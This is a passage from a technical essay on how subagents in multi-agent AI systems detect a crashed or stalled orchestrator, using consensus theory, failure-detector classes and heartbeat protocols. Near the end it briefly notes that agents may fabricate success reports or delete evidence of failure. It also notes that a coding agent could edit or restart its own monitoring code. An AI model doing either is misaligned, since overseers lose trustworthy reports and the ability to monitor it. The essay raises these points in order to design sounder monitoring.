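All of these protocols assume that participants follow the rules, and subagents that vote by exchanging free text may not. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) had groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, running on the small models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, propose numbers and exchange messages to try to agree on one. No agent had a stake in the result, and the network was synchronous, so the 1985 theorem did not apply. Even with no malicious agents, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often. The larger model did better, and so did groups whose prompts did not mention possible saboteurs.

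*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) studied groups with some misbehaving agents and found that prompted agents failed to agree even where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm can reach agreement. Placing a classical consensus filter around the agents restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other, and improved it in more sparsely connected groups. These results may not carry over to stronger models. Still, a few dozen lines of ordinary code can run the vote, with a language model supplying at most one sibling's vote, so a designer has little reason to let the model run it.

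### Removing the orchestrator from a list

The siblings might try to avoid the question of whether the orchestrator has really crashed by keeping a list of group members and agreeing to remove the orchestrator from it. An agent that is off the list counts as gone and loses its authority, even if it is still running. Agreeing on this list is the group membership problem. In its "primary-partition" form, all members must go through the same sequence of lists, so two rival groups cannot exist at once.

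*On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) proves that this problem, too, is unsolvable in an asynchronous system where processes can crash. The result holds even if the protocol may remove or kill running processes that were wrongly suspected of having crashed.

Schiper and Toueg, in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, explain the problem by splitting the task into finding out which processes are up and agreeing on each new version of the list. Neither is possible in a purely asynchronous system. Finding out which processes are up is impossible because a crashed process looks like a slow one. Agreeing on the list is impossible even if its entries have nothing to do with crashes, such as the unsold seats on a flight.

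The proof for three or more processes uses a membership service to hold a vote. Siblings that vote "gone" ask the service to remove process P from the list, and those that vote "not gone" ask it to remove process Q. The first removal decides the result. If the service always worked, the siblings could use it to solve consensus, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

Group membership services nevertheless exist, because the same workarounds apply, including random coin flips and failure detectors. Franceschetti and Bruck (1999) instead weakened the specification in *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem*, requiring only that processes keep a consistent history of the membership lists they have seen.

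The split also matters for setting timeouts. Schiper and Toueg note that wrongly removing a running process makes a lot of work, since the group has to readmit it and bring it up to date, so typical systems wait tens of seconds before doing so. A wrong suspicion during the agreement step is much less disruptive. In many protocols one process coordinates each round, and if the others wrongly suspect it, another takes over, so the timeout can be orders of magnitude shorter. The siblings could therefore replace a silent vote coordinator after a fraction of a second but wait far longer before proposing to remove the orchestrator.

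### When all the siblings are wrong together

None of these methods guarantees that the shared answer is true. Suppose P, Q and R run in the same data centre, and the only link between it and the orchestrator fails at 18:00. The siblings can still reach each other, so they can vote. All three have heard nothing from the orchestrator and vote "gone", and validity then requires them to decide "gone". The consensus protocol has worked correctly, but the answer is false because the orchestrator is still running.

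How strongly three matching reports suggest a crash depends on whether they have a common cause. At the previous section's invented rates of one crash per thousand periods of work and one silence from a live orchestrator per hundred, a single report of silence implied about a 9% chance of a crash. Now suppose all three sibling subagents observe silence.

| Cause of silences from a live orchestrator | Chance of a crash when all three observe silence |
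|---|---|
| Separate and independent for each sibling | About 99.9% |
| One in ten affects all three at once | About 50% |
| Every one affects all three at once | About 9% |

If silences have independent causes, all three siblings hear nothing from a live orchestrator in one period in a million. If one silence in ten has a shared cause, that rises to about one in a thousand, which is also the crash rate. If every silence has a shared cause, the second and third reports add no evidence.

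Many of the causes of silence listed at the beginning inherently affect every subagent at once. A suspended machine sends nothing to anyone. In variant B, a long model turn silences the orchestrator for all subagents, so a unanimous vote that it is gone may mean only that it is still in the middle of that turn. Putting the subagents on separate networks helps only with network faults.

Siblings that run on language models can also influence one another's votes. Ruan and colleagues had models solve problems, read other agents' answers and then answer again. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer on 64 of 100 questions, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer in 100. Discussion can help when an agent can recognise a correct answer once it sees it, but the siblings have no evidence that would settle whether a silent orchestrator has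 crashed. Ruan and colleagues also warn that a majority can agree on a wrong answer, and that the majority can shift in the next round.

A majority vote can even override a reply from the orchestrator, which is the only evidence that settles anything. Suppose P and Q have heard nothing since 18:00, but at 18:26 R gets a reply to a question it sent at 18:25. R now knows that the orchestrator had not crashed before 18:25. P and Q, with only silence to go on, could still outvote R two to one for "gone", and validity would allow it. The subagents would do better to tell one another what they have received and when, so that a fresh reply to any one of them outweighs silence at all the others.

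## Choosing the guarantee a failure detector should give

In an asynchronous system, no failure detector can suspect every crashed orchestrator without ever suspecting a live one, so the designer of a subagent has to choose which mistakes the subagent can tolerate. Chandra and Toueg, who supplied the usual vocabulary for this choice, define a detector by the mistakes it may make, without mentioning timeouts or message formats. A designer can then work out which guarantee a task needs, and separately check whether the system's timing makes a detector with that guarantee possible.

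In this model, every process has its own detector with its own list of suspects, and any two lists may differ at any moment. A process counts as correct in a run if it never crashes in that run, even if it does its work badly.

### Completeness and accuracy

Completeness limits missed crashes, and accuracy limits false suspicions. Strong completeness requires that in every run there is a time after which every correct process permanently suspects every crashed one. Accuracy comes in four versions:

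- Strong accuracy: no process suspects another that has not crashed.
- Weak accuracy: there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
- Eventual strong accuracy: after some time, no correct process suspects any correct process.
- Eventual weak accuracy: after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

Let H(q, t) be the set of processes that q suspects at time t. Strong completeness requires a time T such that, for every correct q and every t ≥ T, H(q, t) contains every crashed process. Eventual strong accuracy requires a time T such that, for every correct q and every t ≥ T, H(q, t) contains no correct process. T can differ from run to run, and no process can tell whether it has passed.

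A failure detector needs both completeness and accuracy to be useful. A detector that always suspects the orchestrator is complete, and one that never suspects it is accurate, but the subagent learns nothing from either.

Chandra and Toueg also define weak completeness, in which only one correct process has to suspect each crashed one. Processes can turn this into strong completeness by sending one another their lists of suspects. If sibling P suspects the orchestrator, it tells Q and R, which add the orchestrator to their own lists and remove it if they hear from it directly. This preserves all four kinds of accuracy, although it spreads P's mistakes to Q and R until the orchestrator's next message reaches them. That leaves four classes of detector, all with strong completeness.

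| Class | Accuracy | What it guarantees about a live orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Strong | The subagent never suspects it |
| Strong | Weak | Nothing, since the process that nobody suspects may be a sibling |
| Eventually perfect | Eventual strong | The subagent stops suspecting it at some point |
| Eventually strong | Eventual weak | Nothing, for the same reason as in the strong class |

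The names are a little misleading, because a "strong" detector has only weak accuracy. The last column matters most to a subagent that cares about one particular process. A detector can be eventually strong even if every subagent suspects a healthy orchestrator for the whole job, as long as they all eventually stop suspecting some other process, such as Q. Only the perfect and eventually perfect classes guarantee anything about the orchestrator.

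Even an eventually perfect detector has no deadline by which it must stop making mistakes. It could falsely suspect the orchestrator ten times during the 40-minute job, the last time in minute 39.

### What partial synchrony assumes

Whether anyone can build these detectors depends on what the system guarantees about time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes two kinds of partially synchronous system, both with a limit on how long a message takes and a limit on how much faster one process can run than another. In one, both limits hold from the start, but nobody knows their values. In the other, the values are known, but the limits hold only after an unknown "global stabilisation time", which can differ from run to run. Messages sent before that time may get lost.

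Chandra and Toueg combine the two, so the limits are unknown and hold only after an unknown time. This is the weakest of the three assumptions, so a detector that works under it also works under the other two.

In variant A, the period before stabilisation might include a network outage or a machine that sleeps and wakes. Afterwards, every heartbeat arrives within some limit, perhaps three seconds, but the subagent is never told what the limit is. Variant B needs more care because the second limit has to cover long model turns, during which the orchestrator is a slow process. Such a limit exists if the software aborts any turn after ten minutes, but if turns can run indefinitely, the assumption may never hold.

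A real network won't reach a point after which it behaves well forever. *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* (Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, 1996) explains that good behaviour only has to last long enough for the task to finish. The paper uses "forever" because an asynchronous model has no way to specify how long that is.

### A timeout that grows after each mistake

Under the weakest of these assumptions, Chandra and Toueg show that a short program gives an eventually perfect detector. Every process runs the following steps:

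1. Start with an empty list of suspects and a default timeout for each other process.
2. At regular intervals, send "I am alive" to all the others.
3. Also at regular intervals, check each process that is not on the list. If no message has come from it within its timeout, measured on the checker's own clock, add it to the list.
4. When a message arrives from a process on the list, remove that process and lengthen its timeout by one tick.

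Suppose the default timeout is 25 seconds and a tick is one second. In run 2 of the earlier example, the network delays two heartbeats from a live orchestrator. The subagent adds the orchestrator to its list at 18:25. When the heartbeats arrive at 18:30, the subagent removes it and raises the timeout to 26 seconds.

Strong completeness holds because a crashed orchestrator has sent only finitely many messages. After the last one arrives, the timeout expires again, and nothing can take the orchestrator off the list of suspects. An old message can still cause a temporary mistake. In the earlier example, a heartbeat arrives at 18:40, after the orchestrator has crashed, so the subagent withdraws its suspicion and raises the timeout to 26 seconds. At 19:06 it suspects the orchestrator again, permanently.

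Eventual strong accuracy requires that the subagent eventually stop suspecting, for good, an orchestrator that never crashes. If the subagent's timeout expires only a finite number of times, the next heartbeat after the last expiry clears the orchestrator permanently. The timeout cannot expire infinitely often, because each expiry lengthens it, and enough expiries would make it longer than the longest gap that the system's limits allow between heartbeats. Once those limits take hold, a timeout that long cannot expire while the orchestrator is running.

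The proof does not bound how long this takes. Suppose that once the network has settled, gaps between heartbeats can approach 60 seconds but never reach it. If the timeout grows from 25 seconds by one second after each mistake, it can expire wrongly up to 35 more times, and the silences that cause those mistakes would take up at least 24.5 minutes of a 40-minute job. Doubling the timeout after each mistake also satisfies the proof and would allow at most two mistakes, at 25 and 50 seconds. But the subagent would then take longer to notice a real crash, because the timeout would be 100 seconds.

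In a purely asynchronous system, the algorithm can keep making mistakes forever. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) points out that without a limit on delay, messages from a correct process might always arrive after the timeout expires. The first silence might last 26 seconds, the next 27 and so on, each finite but longer than the current timeout.

### Voting with a detector that makes mistakes

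An eventually strong detector guarantees nothing about the orchestrator, but the siblings can use it to hold a vote that always finishes, provided that more than half of them are correct. Chandra and Toueg's protocol runs in rounds, and in each round a different sibling acts as coordinator. Every sibling keeps a current answer, which starts as its own vote, and a stamp recording the round in which it last adopted a proposal, initially zero. With three siblings, a round goes as follows:

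1. Each sibling sends its answer and stamp to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator waits for two of these messages, which may include its own. It picks the answer with the highest stamp and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each sibling waits until the proposal arrives or its detector suspects the coordinator. If the proposal comes first, the sibling adopts it, stamps it with the current round and replies "yes". Otherwise it replies "no".
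4. The coordinator waits for two replies. If both are "yes", it tells everyone to decide on its proposal, and each sibling passes the decision on. If not, the next round begins with a new coordinator.

The protocol uses the detector only in the third step. Harvard's *Failure detectors*, lecture notes from 2026, explains that this is the only step where a sibling waits for one particular process and would be stuck if it had crashed. In the other steps, the coordinator needs messages from any two siblings, and two are always running.

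A false suspicion can delay the siblings by a round but cannot make them disagree. Say Q coordinates round 1 and proposes "not gone". Q and R adopt it, but P wrongly suspects Q and replies "no". If Q counts its own reply and P's, it cannot decide, so R coordinates round 2. R needs answers from two of the three siblings, and any two include Q or R. At least one answer is therefore "not gone" with stamp 1, the highest stamp so far, and R must propose it again. R would also have to propose "not gone" if Q had received R's "yes" before P's "no" and decided in round 1, so no later round can overturn that decision.

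P sends Q a "no" even though it believes Q has crashed. According to the Harvard notes, this lets a wrongly suspected coordinator give up and move on, when it might otherwise wait forever for replies.

The vote ends because the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one correct sibling. Then, when that sibling coordinates, every reply is "yes". If that never happens, the vote may go on forever, but the siblings still never decide differently. A designer can apply this to other systems by using the detector only to decide when to proceed, and using other checks to prevent harm.

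Even an eventually perfect detector does not remove the need for a majority. Chandra and Toueg prove that two halves of a group separated by the network may still decide differently, because the detector is allowed to suspect the wrong processes while the separation lasts. With a strong detector, processes can reach consensus as long as one survives, because there is one correct process that nobody ever suspects.

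### Why the asynchronous system has no such detector

Chandra and Toueg's voting protocol also implies that nobody can build an eventually strong detector in a purely asynchronous system. If someone could build one using only messages and deterministic steps, the siblings could run the protocol on top of it, and the combination would be a deterministic protocol that solves consensus with one possible crash. Fischer and colleagues proved that no such protocol exists, so the detector cannot exist. The same argument rules out the other three classes, since each gives at least as much information.

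Adding a failure detector to the asynchronous model amounts to adding an assumption about time. The theorem still applies when the subagent's code uses a timeout, because a timeout gives a useful guarantee only if delays eventually become bounded.

Chandra and colleagues proved that an "eventually weak" detector gives the least information about crashes that is enough for consensus when a majority of processes are correct. Any detector that makes consensus possible, whatever form its output takes, can be used to build it. The eventually weak detector combines weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy, and processes can turn it into an eventually strong one by sharing their lists of suspected processes.

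The proof uses a detector called Omega, which outputs one process that it currently trusts. Omega only has to ensure that all correct processes eventually trust the same correct process forever. It can replace an eventually weak detector, since each process can suspect every process except the one it trusts.

Getting Omega out of an arbitrary detector is harder. The processes record the detector's outputs, share the records and use them to simulate many possible runs of the consensus protocol. They then look for a point in the simulations where the outcome depends on a single process. That process must be correct. If it had crashed, the others could never find out what it had done and so could never decide, but the protocol guarantees that they do. All the correct processes eventually identify the same process this way and trust it.

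The siblings can finish their vote without knowing which processes have crashed. They only need to eventually settle on one live sibling to coordinate it, even if they are always wrong about whether the orchestrator has crashed.

### No perfect detector under partial synchrony

Partial synchrony allows eventually perfect and eventually strong failure detectors. But Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo proved in *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems* (2004) that nobody can build a perfect or even a strong detector in any of the three partially synchronous models, even if at most one process can crash.

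The impossibility argument for the perfect class uses a pair of runs like those that show why silence cannot prove a crash. The run with a live but delayed orchestrator is still possible under partial synchrony, because the unknown limit on delay may be longer than the silence that makes the subagent suspect a crash, or the stabilisation time may come after that suspicion.

Ruling out the strong class takes a longer chain of delays. Suppose the system consists of the orchestrator and three siblings, P, Q and R, and none of them crashes. The network first delays the orchestrator's messages until the others suspect it, which they must do because it may have crashed. It then does the same to P, Q and R in turn. Every process has now been suspected, which violates weak accuracy, the requirement that at least one process is never suspected.

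A perfect detector needs known timing limits that hold from the start, as in the earlier example where 12 seconds of silence proved a crash. Without them, the subagent can have at most an eventually perfect detector.

Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui, in *A Realistic Look At Failure Detectors* (2002), add that the strong class is no easier to implement than the perfect class when any number of processes may crash. They consider only "realistic" detectors, which cannot foresee crashes. If such a detector wrongly suspects a running process P, every other process could then crash, leaving P as the only correct process when the detector has already suspected it. To guarantee weak accuracy, the detector must therefore never suspect a live process, which makes it perfect.

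### Did a last instruction go out?

A subagent may need to know more than whether the orchestrator is running. Suppose the orchestrator was due to tell all three siblings at 18:00 either to go on to a second database or to stop after the first. If no instruction has arrived, it may still be on its way, or the orchestrator may have crashed before sending it.

If the siblings want a definite and shared answer, they have to solve a problem called terminating reliable broadcast. Each sibling must deliver either the instruction or a notice saying "no message". To deliver something here means to pass it to the part of the program that acts on it. Chandra and Toueg set four requirements:

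- Termination: every correct sibling eventually delivers exactly one of the two.
- Validity: if the orchestrator is correct and sends an instruction, the orchestrator itself eventually delivers it, and so, by agreement, do the siblings.
- Agreement: if one correct process delivers something, all correct processes deliver the same thing.
- Integrity: a process delivers an instruction only if the orchestrator sent it.

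Together these requirements mean that a correct sibling may deliver "no message" only if the orchestrator really does crash.

Without the termination requirement, the siblings don't need a failure detector, even in an asynchronous system. Each sibling can pass on the instruction the first time it receives it, before acting on it. If one correct sibling acts on the instruction, all the others eventually receive it too. But if the orchestrator crashes without sending anything, the siblings wait forever.

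With a perfect detector, the siblings can solve the full problem. In an algorithm from EPFL lecture slides, each process waits until the instruction arrives or its detector reports that the sender has crashed. It proposes the instruction in the first case and "no message" in the second. The processes then run consensus on their proposals and deliver the result.

An eventually perfect detector is not enough, even with a single subagent. If the orchestrator crashes before sending anything, termination requires the subagent to deliver "no message" at some time t. Now suppose the orchestrator is running and sends "stop" at 18:00, but the network delays the message until after t. The detector may still be making mistakes at t, so the subagent may see exactly what it saw in the first case. It then delivers "no message" even though a live orchestrator has told it to stop.

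Chandra and Toueg state that processes with a perfect detector can solve terminating reliable broadcast however many of them crash. Detectors of the other three classes are not enough, even if at most one process may crash. If processes have to solve the problem repeatedly, with each acting as sender, they need a detector at least as strong as a perfect one.

Even a perfect detector may lead to an outcome that the designer does not want. Suppose the orchestrator sends "stop" and crashes, and the instruction reaches only Q. P and R propose "no message", and the consensus may settle on that. The requirements allow this because the orchestrator has crashed, but Q then has to disregard an instruction it received. For a stop instruction, it would be safer for Q to stop at once and pass the message on to the others.

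The subagent can often avoid needing to know whether the orchestrator has crashed or is only slow. It can establish that no instruction had reached it, or any sibling that replied to it, by a certain time, but not that the orchestrator never sent one. The task message can allow for this by requiring an explicit go-ahead before the siblings start on the second database. They then wait whether the orchestrator crashed before sending the go-ahead or the network is still delaying it.

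### Matching the guarantee to the action

A designer can choose a guarantee by asking what would happen if the subagent suspected a live orchestrator at the worst possible moment. If the mistake would only waste time, eventual accuracy is enough. If the subagent would do something that a later heartbeat cannot undo, it needs strong accuracy, which partial synchrony cannot provide. Chandra and Toueg list a form of leader election among the problems that can be solved with a perfect detector but not with an eventually weak one. A subagent that takes over has a similar problem, because the job must never have two orchestrators at once.

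| What the subagent means to do | Guarantee it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause until heartbeats return | Eventually perfect | Completeness ensures that it does pause after a crash. A false suspicion only delays the work, and eventual accuracy means that such pauses stop recurring |
| Finish the assigned work and report | Eventually perfect, and only for the report | The work does not depend on the detector. Completeness prevents an endless wait for a crashed orchestrator to acknowledge the report, and eventual accuracy prevents the subagent from giving up on a live one for good |
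| Agree with its siblings on a next step | Eventually strong, with a majority of siblings correct | A false suspicion of the coordinator costs a round of voting and cannot make the siblings decide differently |
| Act on the belief that no last instruction went out | Perfect | One false suspicion could make it ignore an instruction that is still on its way |
| Take over as orchestrator | Perfect | One false suspicion puts two orchestrators in charge of the same records. Under partial synchrony, suspicion alone can never justify taking over, so the old orchestrator must first lose the ability to act |

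## Choosing which sign of life to watch

Failure detector guarantees apply to the process that sends the messages. The examples so far have treated the orchestrator and the program that sends its heartbeats as one process, but they are often separate. An orchestrator consists of a loop that calls the model and its tools, a program that runs the loop, and perhaps a second program that sends heartbeats. Any of these can stop while another keeps running, so a designer has to decide which one the subagent needs to monitor.

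| Signal | What its arrival shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat from a separate program | That program was running when it sent the message | The orchestrator's loop is stuck, or its process has ended |
| Signal from the orchestrator's own loop | The loop reached the point where it sends | The orchestrator is doing its work badly |
| Progress record | The loop finished another step | The steps achieve nothing |
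| Reply to a probe | Whatever answers probes was running after the subagent asked | The same faults as a heartbeat, if a separate program answers |
| Reply to a probe sent through a third party | The same, and at least one network route works | The same faults as a direct probe |
| Exit notice | A particular process has ended | A process that is stuck but has not ended |

### Beside the loop or inside it

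If something happens to the orchestrator at 18:00, variant A, which has a separate heartbeat program, behaves differently from variant B, in which the orchestrator signals between model turns.

| Event at 18:00 | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loses power | Silence | Silence |
| A four-minute model call begins | 24 more heartbeats by 22:00 | Silence until 22:00 |
| A tool call hangs for good | 132 more heartbeats by the end of the job | Silence |
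| The orchestrator's process crashes, but the heartbeat program survives | 132 more heartbeats by the end of the job | Silence |

In variant A, the subagent never suspects the orchestrator during an ordinary model call, but it misses the last two faults. When the heartbeat program survives an orchestrator crash, it breaks completeness because the timeout never expires. A designer can prevent this by tying the heartbeat to the orchestrator's process. TeaParty's *Bidirectional Heartbeat Liveness*, a design note for a system that runs nested teams of agents, proposes a heartbeat writer that stops when the agent's process exits, but TeaParty has not implemented it.

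In variant B, the subagent notices all the faults but cannot distinguish them from a long model call. A similar problem prompted TeaParty's proposal. TeaParty's existing watchdog, a program that looks for stalled agents, measures progress by the lead agent's output. A lead waiting for results from background agents produces no output, so the watchdog kills it and everything below it, destroying work in progress. As a stopgap, TeaParty extended the time limit to two hours whenever background agents are running, but the watchdog then cannot detect a stalled background agent.

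Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, avoid the choice by using two timers. In their design, agents buy services from one another over a blockchain, and each agent has a "sidecar", a small program that runs next to it and handles its communication. If a sidecar hears nothing from its counterpart for three seconds, it marks the counterpart as unreachable and closes the channel between them. Ruan and Zhang put the typical response time of a language model at 200 to 800 milliseconds, with the slowest 1% of calls taking at least 5 to 20 seconds. They cite no source for these figures. If the figures are right, at least one call in a hundred would exceed the three-second limit, and a heartbeat with that limit tied to the model's answers "would flag legitimate inference as a crash".

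The sidecar therefore acknowledges heartbeats within milliseconds, whether or not the model has finished. These replies show only that the sidecar is running. The caller sets a separate time limit for the model's answer to each request, and the caller's sidecar warns if that limit is less than 1.5 times the agent's declared 99th-percentile response time. Ruan and Zhang's measurements suggest that this limit may need to be long. In small tests with three agent frameworks, 95th-percentile interaction latency was 44.8 seconds for AutoGen, 46.2 for CrewAI and 3.4 for LangGraph. Ruan and Zhang leave long-running tests of crashes and network cuts to later work.

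A subagent can copy the first timer directly. It can use the second only after asking the orchestrator something, because otherwise it has no answer to wait for.

### Adding a record of progress

Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop, but a loop that blocks while it waits for the model cannot send any. A six-minute model call would exceed their protocol's maximum heartbeat interval of 300 seconds. Asynchronous code can send heartbeats while it waits for the model, but those heartbeats continue even if the model never answers, much as they would from a separate program.

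In the protocol, each heartbeat can include a counter that the agent raises whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. The agent can declare how long the counter may go without rising. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter does not rise within that time, the status server marks the agent as "stalled" until the counter rises again. A heartbeat can also include a short code for what the agent is waiting on, such as a model call or a tool call.

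For the 40-minute job, a sensible design is to keep variant A's separate program and have it copy the loop's counter into every heartbeat. If the heartbeats stop, the subagent suspects a crash. If they continue but the counter stays the same past a much longer limit, it suspects a stuck loop. The four-minute model call then produces 24 heartbeats with the same counter value, which is not enough for the subagent to react.

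The subagent also needs to know whether the orchestrator has anything to do. An orchestrator that has handed out all its work may correctly spend 40 minutes just waiting for the subagent's report. Gosmar and colleagues allow for this by not expecting progress on tasks that an agent has delegated. A heartbeat in the example should therefore indicate whether the orchestrator is working or waiting for results.

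A counter of completed model calls can rise even when the orchestrator is making no progress, because an agent that keeps making the same plan completes a call each time. A count of results that the orchestrator has checked and accepted would be harder to raise this way, but it would also change less often.

### Notices that a process has ended

Steinder and Franke mention SIGCHLD, the traditional exit notice that an operating system sends to a parent process when its child crashes. It helps an orchestrator watch a subagent on the same machine, but it doesn't help a subagent watch its orchestrator.

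TeaParty names two other mechanisms that a child process can use, kqueue on macOS and pidfd_open on Linux, which notify a watcher as soon as a chosen process ends. On macOS, a child can also see that its parent process number has changed to 1, which means the original parent has exited. None of these mechanisms detects a stalled process, and the notifications are lost if the watcher crashes. TeaParty therefore treats kqueue and pidfd_open as a possible later addition to heartbeats.

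In its proposed check for a dead parent, each agent updates a heartbeat file every 30 seconds. If the parent's file has not changed for 120 seconds, the child asks the operating system whether a process with the parent's process number still exists. If one does, the child compares that process's start time with the one recorded in the file, which guards against the reuse of process numbers that caused Claude Code's lock-file fault.

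In the example, the machines are separate, so a supervisor on the orchestrator's machine has to send the notice over the network. The heartbeat program can do this by reporting that the orchestrator's process has ended before it stops sending heartbeats. The sidecars in AGNT2 work similarly. Each checks the agent beside it every second by default and removes the agent from the registry of available services if it stays down too long. A sidecar cannot tell whether the agent ran out of memory, crashed or exited normally.

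An orchestrator that stops on purpose can announce it. In Gosmar and colleagues' protocol, an agent that shuts down cleanly sends a final message, and the server then stops expecting heartbeats from it. An orchestrator that ends its turn while its subagents work, as in OpenClaw, could announce that it has paused and still needs the results.

A power cut stops the supervisor too, so the subagent still needs heartbeats and a timeout.

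### Healthy heartbeats, failing work

A stuck loop behind a regular heartbeat is an example of gray failure, in which a component passes its health checks but no longer works properly. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues say a system has a gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes that it is unhealthy, while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. They attribute most incidents in cloud systems to gray failure, based on their experience at Microsoft rather than on a published count.

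In one case from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, some virtual machines lost most of their network connectivity, for example because of a faulty driver. The monitor did not detect the problem because the heartbeats did not use that network. Instead, a program on the host computer collected them locally and passed them on. As a result, nobody repaired the machines until a customer complained.

The heartbeats in variant A can hide a similar fault. Suppose they arrive every 10 seconds, but the orchestrator has not answered a question about a damaged customer record for 15 minutes. The subagent's detector is right not to suspect a crash, but the subagent still lacks the direction it needs. Recording unanswered questions alongside the heartbeats would make this mismatch visible. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring several vital signs and sending probes that imitate what applications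 do. In this example, such a probe would be a question that the orchestrator's loop must answer, rather than one the heartbeat program can answer for it. They warn that frequent probes can add load to a component that is already struggling.

An agent that uses a language model can also respond promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, count this as a gray failure if the agent stays below its normal ability, since even a healthy agent makes some mistakes. Their main experiment used six agents and tasks from three tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Each task required at least two agents with different abilities. They made two agents fail by replacing their model, gpt-oss-120b, with the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The agents remained available and kept all their connections, so a heartbeat monitor would not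 have detected the failures.

In *MeshHeal*, neighbouring agents with the right ability score every piece of work before anyone uses it and can replace poor work. A detector then compares each agent's scores with those of healthy neighbours on the same kind of task. It averages the last eight differences and stops giving the agent ordinary work after two strongly abnormal results in a row. Occasional test tasks let an agent return once it has recovered.

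While the two agents were degraded, this system solved 83.9% of tasks, compared with 80.7% for Symphony, the best of the existing systems tested. It used about 51,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per task, compared with Symphony's 115,000. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the detector isolated one degraded agent after an average of 8.0 tasks and the other after 12.4, with a range of 2 to 22.

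The same test shows how much a degraded orchestrator matters. Chen and colleagues included a version of AutoGen in which one agent managed every task. It solved 65.9% of problems when only an ordinary worker was degraded and 13.5% when only the manager was.

The replacement model was so weak that the faults were easy to see. Reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents 0.08. With a somewhat better replacement, Gemma 3 4B, a detector with a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents and both degraded ones. Comparing agents with their neighbours still found both degraded agents and isolated no healthy ones.

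A subagent can't easily use this method on its orchestrator. It has only one orchestrator and no peers doing the same work to compare with it. The subagent may also receive only a task message and a few corrections, so even an average delay of eight tasks is longer than its whole assignment. It can check whether an instruction makes sense, but one bad instruction is weak evidence that the orchestrator has degraded.

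### Do classical detectors fit AI agents?

Steinder and Franke argue that classical failure detectors rest on two assumptions that do not hold for agents. The first is that processes fail by crashing, with or without recovery, and the second is that an outsider can observe health as a yes or no. In their view, an agent can return a success code with a wrong answer, lose track of its context, or misunderstand other agents. It may also fabricate a report of success or delete evidence of failure, so they conclude that a platform cannot assume an agent's report about itself is true.

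A crash detector cannot show whether an agent is doing its job, and the same is true of ordinary software. Years before language-model agents were common, Huang and colleagues described request handlers that hang while heartbeats continue. The process that runs an agent can still crash, and the proofs that silence cannot distinguish a crashed process from a slow one apply to it unchanged. Chandra and Toueg's classes of failure detectors allow for wrong suspicions, so they do not require anyone to observe health as a yes or no.

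The objection about false reports depends on what writes the signal. A few lines of ordinary code can send heartbeats and count completed model calls without consulting the model, so the model can't misreport them. This protection fails if the agent can edit or restart that code, as a coding agent with broad access to its own machine may be able to. A progress summary written by the model deserves less trust than a counter kept by the surrounding software. Gosmar and colleagues point out that an agent taken over by an attacker can send well-formed heartbeats indefinitely.

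A designer can still use the classical failure detector to decide whether the orchestrator has crashed, but should not treat a regular heartbeat as evidence that the orchestrator's instructions are sound.

### Asking directly and through others

The subagent can probe the orchestrator as well as wait for its heartbeats. In the protocol of Gosmar and colleagues, when an agent's heartbeats stop, the status server may send a request to an address that the agent declared in advance. A reply does not restore the agent's status, but it changes the recorded reason for the silence, since an agent that answers but has stopped reporting probably has a fault in its reporting path. Probing works only if the agent accepts incoming connections, which firewalls often prevent.

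A failed probe may also mean that the route between the two machines is broken. SWIM, a protocol that lets a large group of machines keep track of which members are up, reduces this problem by asking other members to help. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe the procedure. With the orchestrator and the three sibling subagents P, Q and R as members, it would go as follows:

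1. In each period, P chooses one member to check, in this case the orchestrator, and sends it a ping.
2. If no reply arrives in time, P asks Q and R to ping the orchestrator as well.
3. If either gets a reply, it forwards the reply to P, and P does not suspect the orchestrator.
4. If P has received no reply by the end of the period, it marks the orchestrator as suspected and spreads the suspicion through the group.
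5. The orchestrator can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive. If no refutation arrives before a further timeout, the group declares it faulty.

Each announcement includes a number that only the orchestrator can increase, and an announcement cancels a suspicion only if its number is higher than the suspicion's. A delayed message sent before the suspicion therefore cannot cancel it, whereas an old heartbeat can in a simpler detector.

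If a separate program answers the pings, Q and R can confirm that the orchestrator's machine is reachable but not that its loop is running. Q and R also help less when all three siblings depend on the same network link.

### When the watcher is at fault

Sometimes the subagent misses heartbeats because of a problem on its own side. Suppose its machine goes to sleep at 18:00 and wakes at 28:00. The orchestrator sent 60 heartbeats in that time, but the last one the subagent recorded is ten minutes old. If the subagent checks the timeout before a new heartbeat arrives, it wrongly suspects that the orchestrator has crashed.

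A long model call in the subagent can cause the same mistake. If the subagent's software reads heartbeats only between model turns, six heartbeats go unread during a 60-second turn. A separate receiver that records when each heartbeat arrives avoids this.

Dadgar and colleagues, who work at the software company HashiCorp, found this kind of error in real deployments of SWIM. A member with an overloaded processor handles replies and refutations late, so it declares healthy members faulty. It then passes these errors on to others. Their remedy, Lifeguard, makes each member keep a score from 0 to 8 for its own health. The score rises by one when:

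- a probe fails;
- the member has to refute a suspicion about itself;
- a helper that the member asked to ping someone fails to report back at all, even to say that it got no reply.

Each successful probe lowers the score by one. A member waits for a reply for half a second multiplied by one more than its score, so a member in poor health waits up to 4.5 seconds. Lifeguard also gives each new suspicion a long time limit and shortens it as other members independently report the same suspicion. A member that isn't receiving messages properly doesn't receive these reports, so it keeps waiting.

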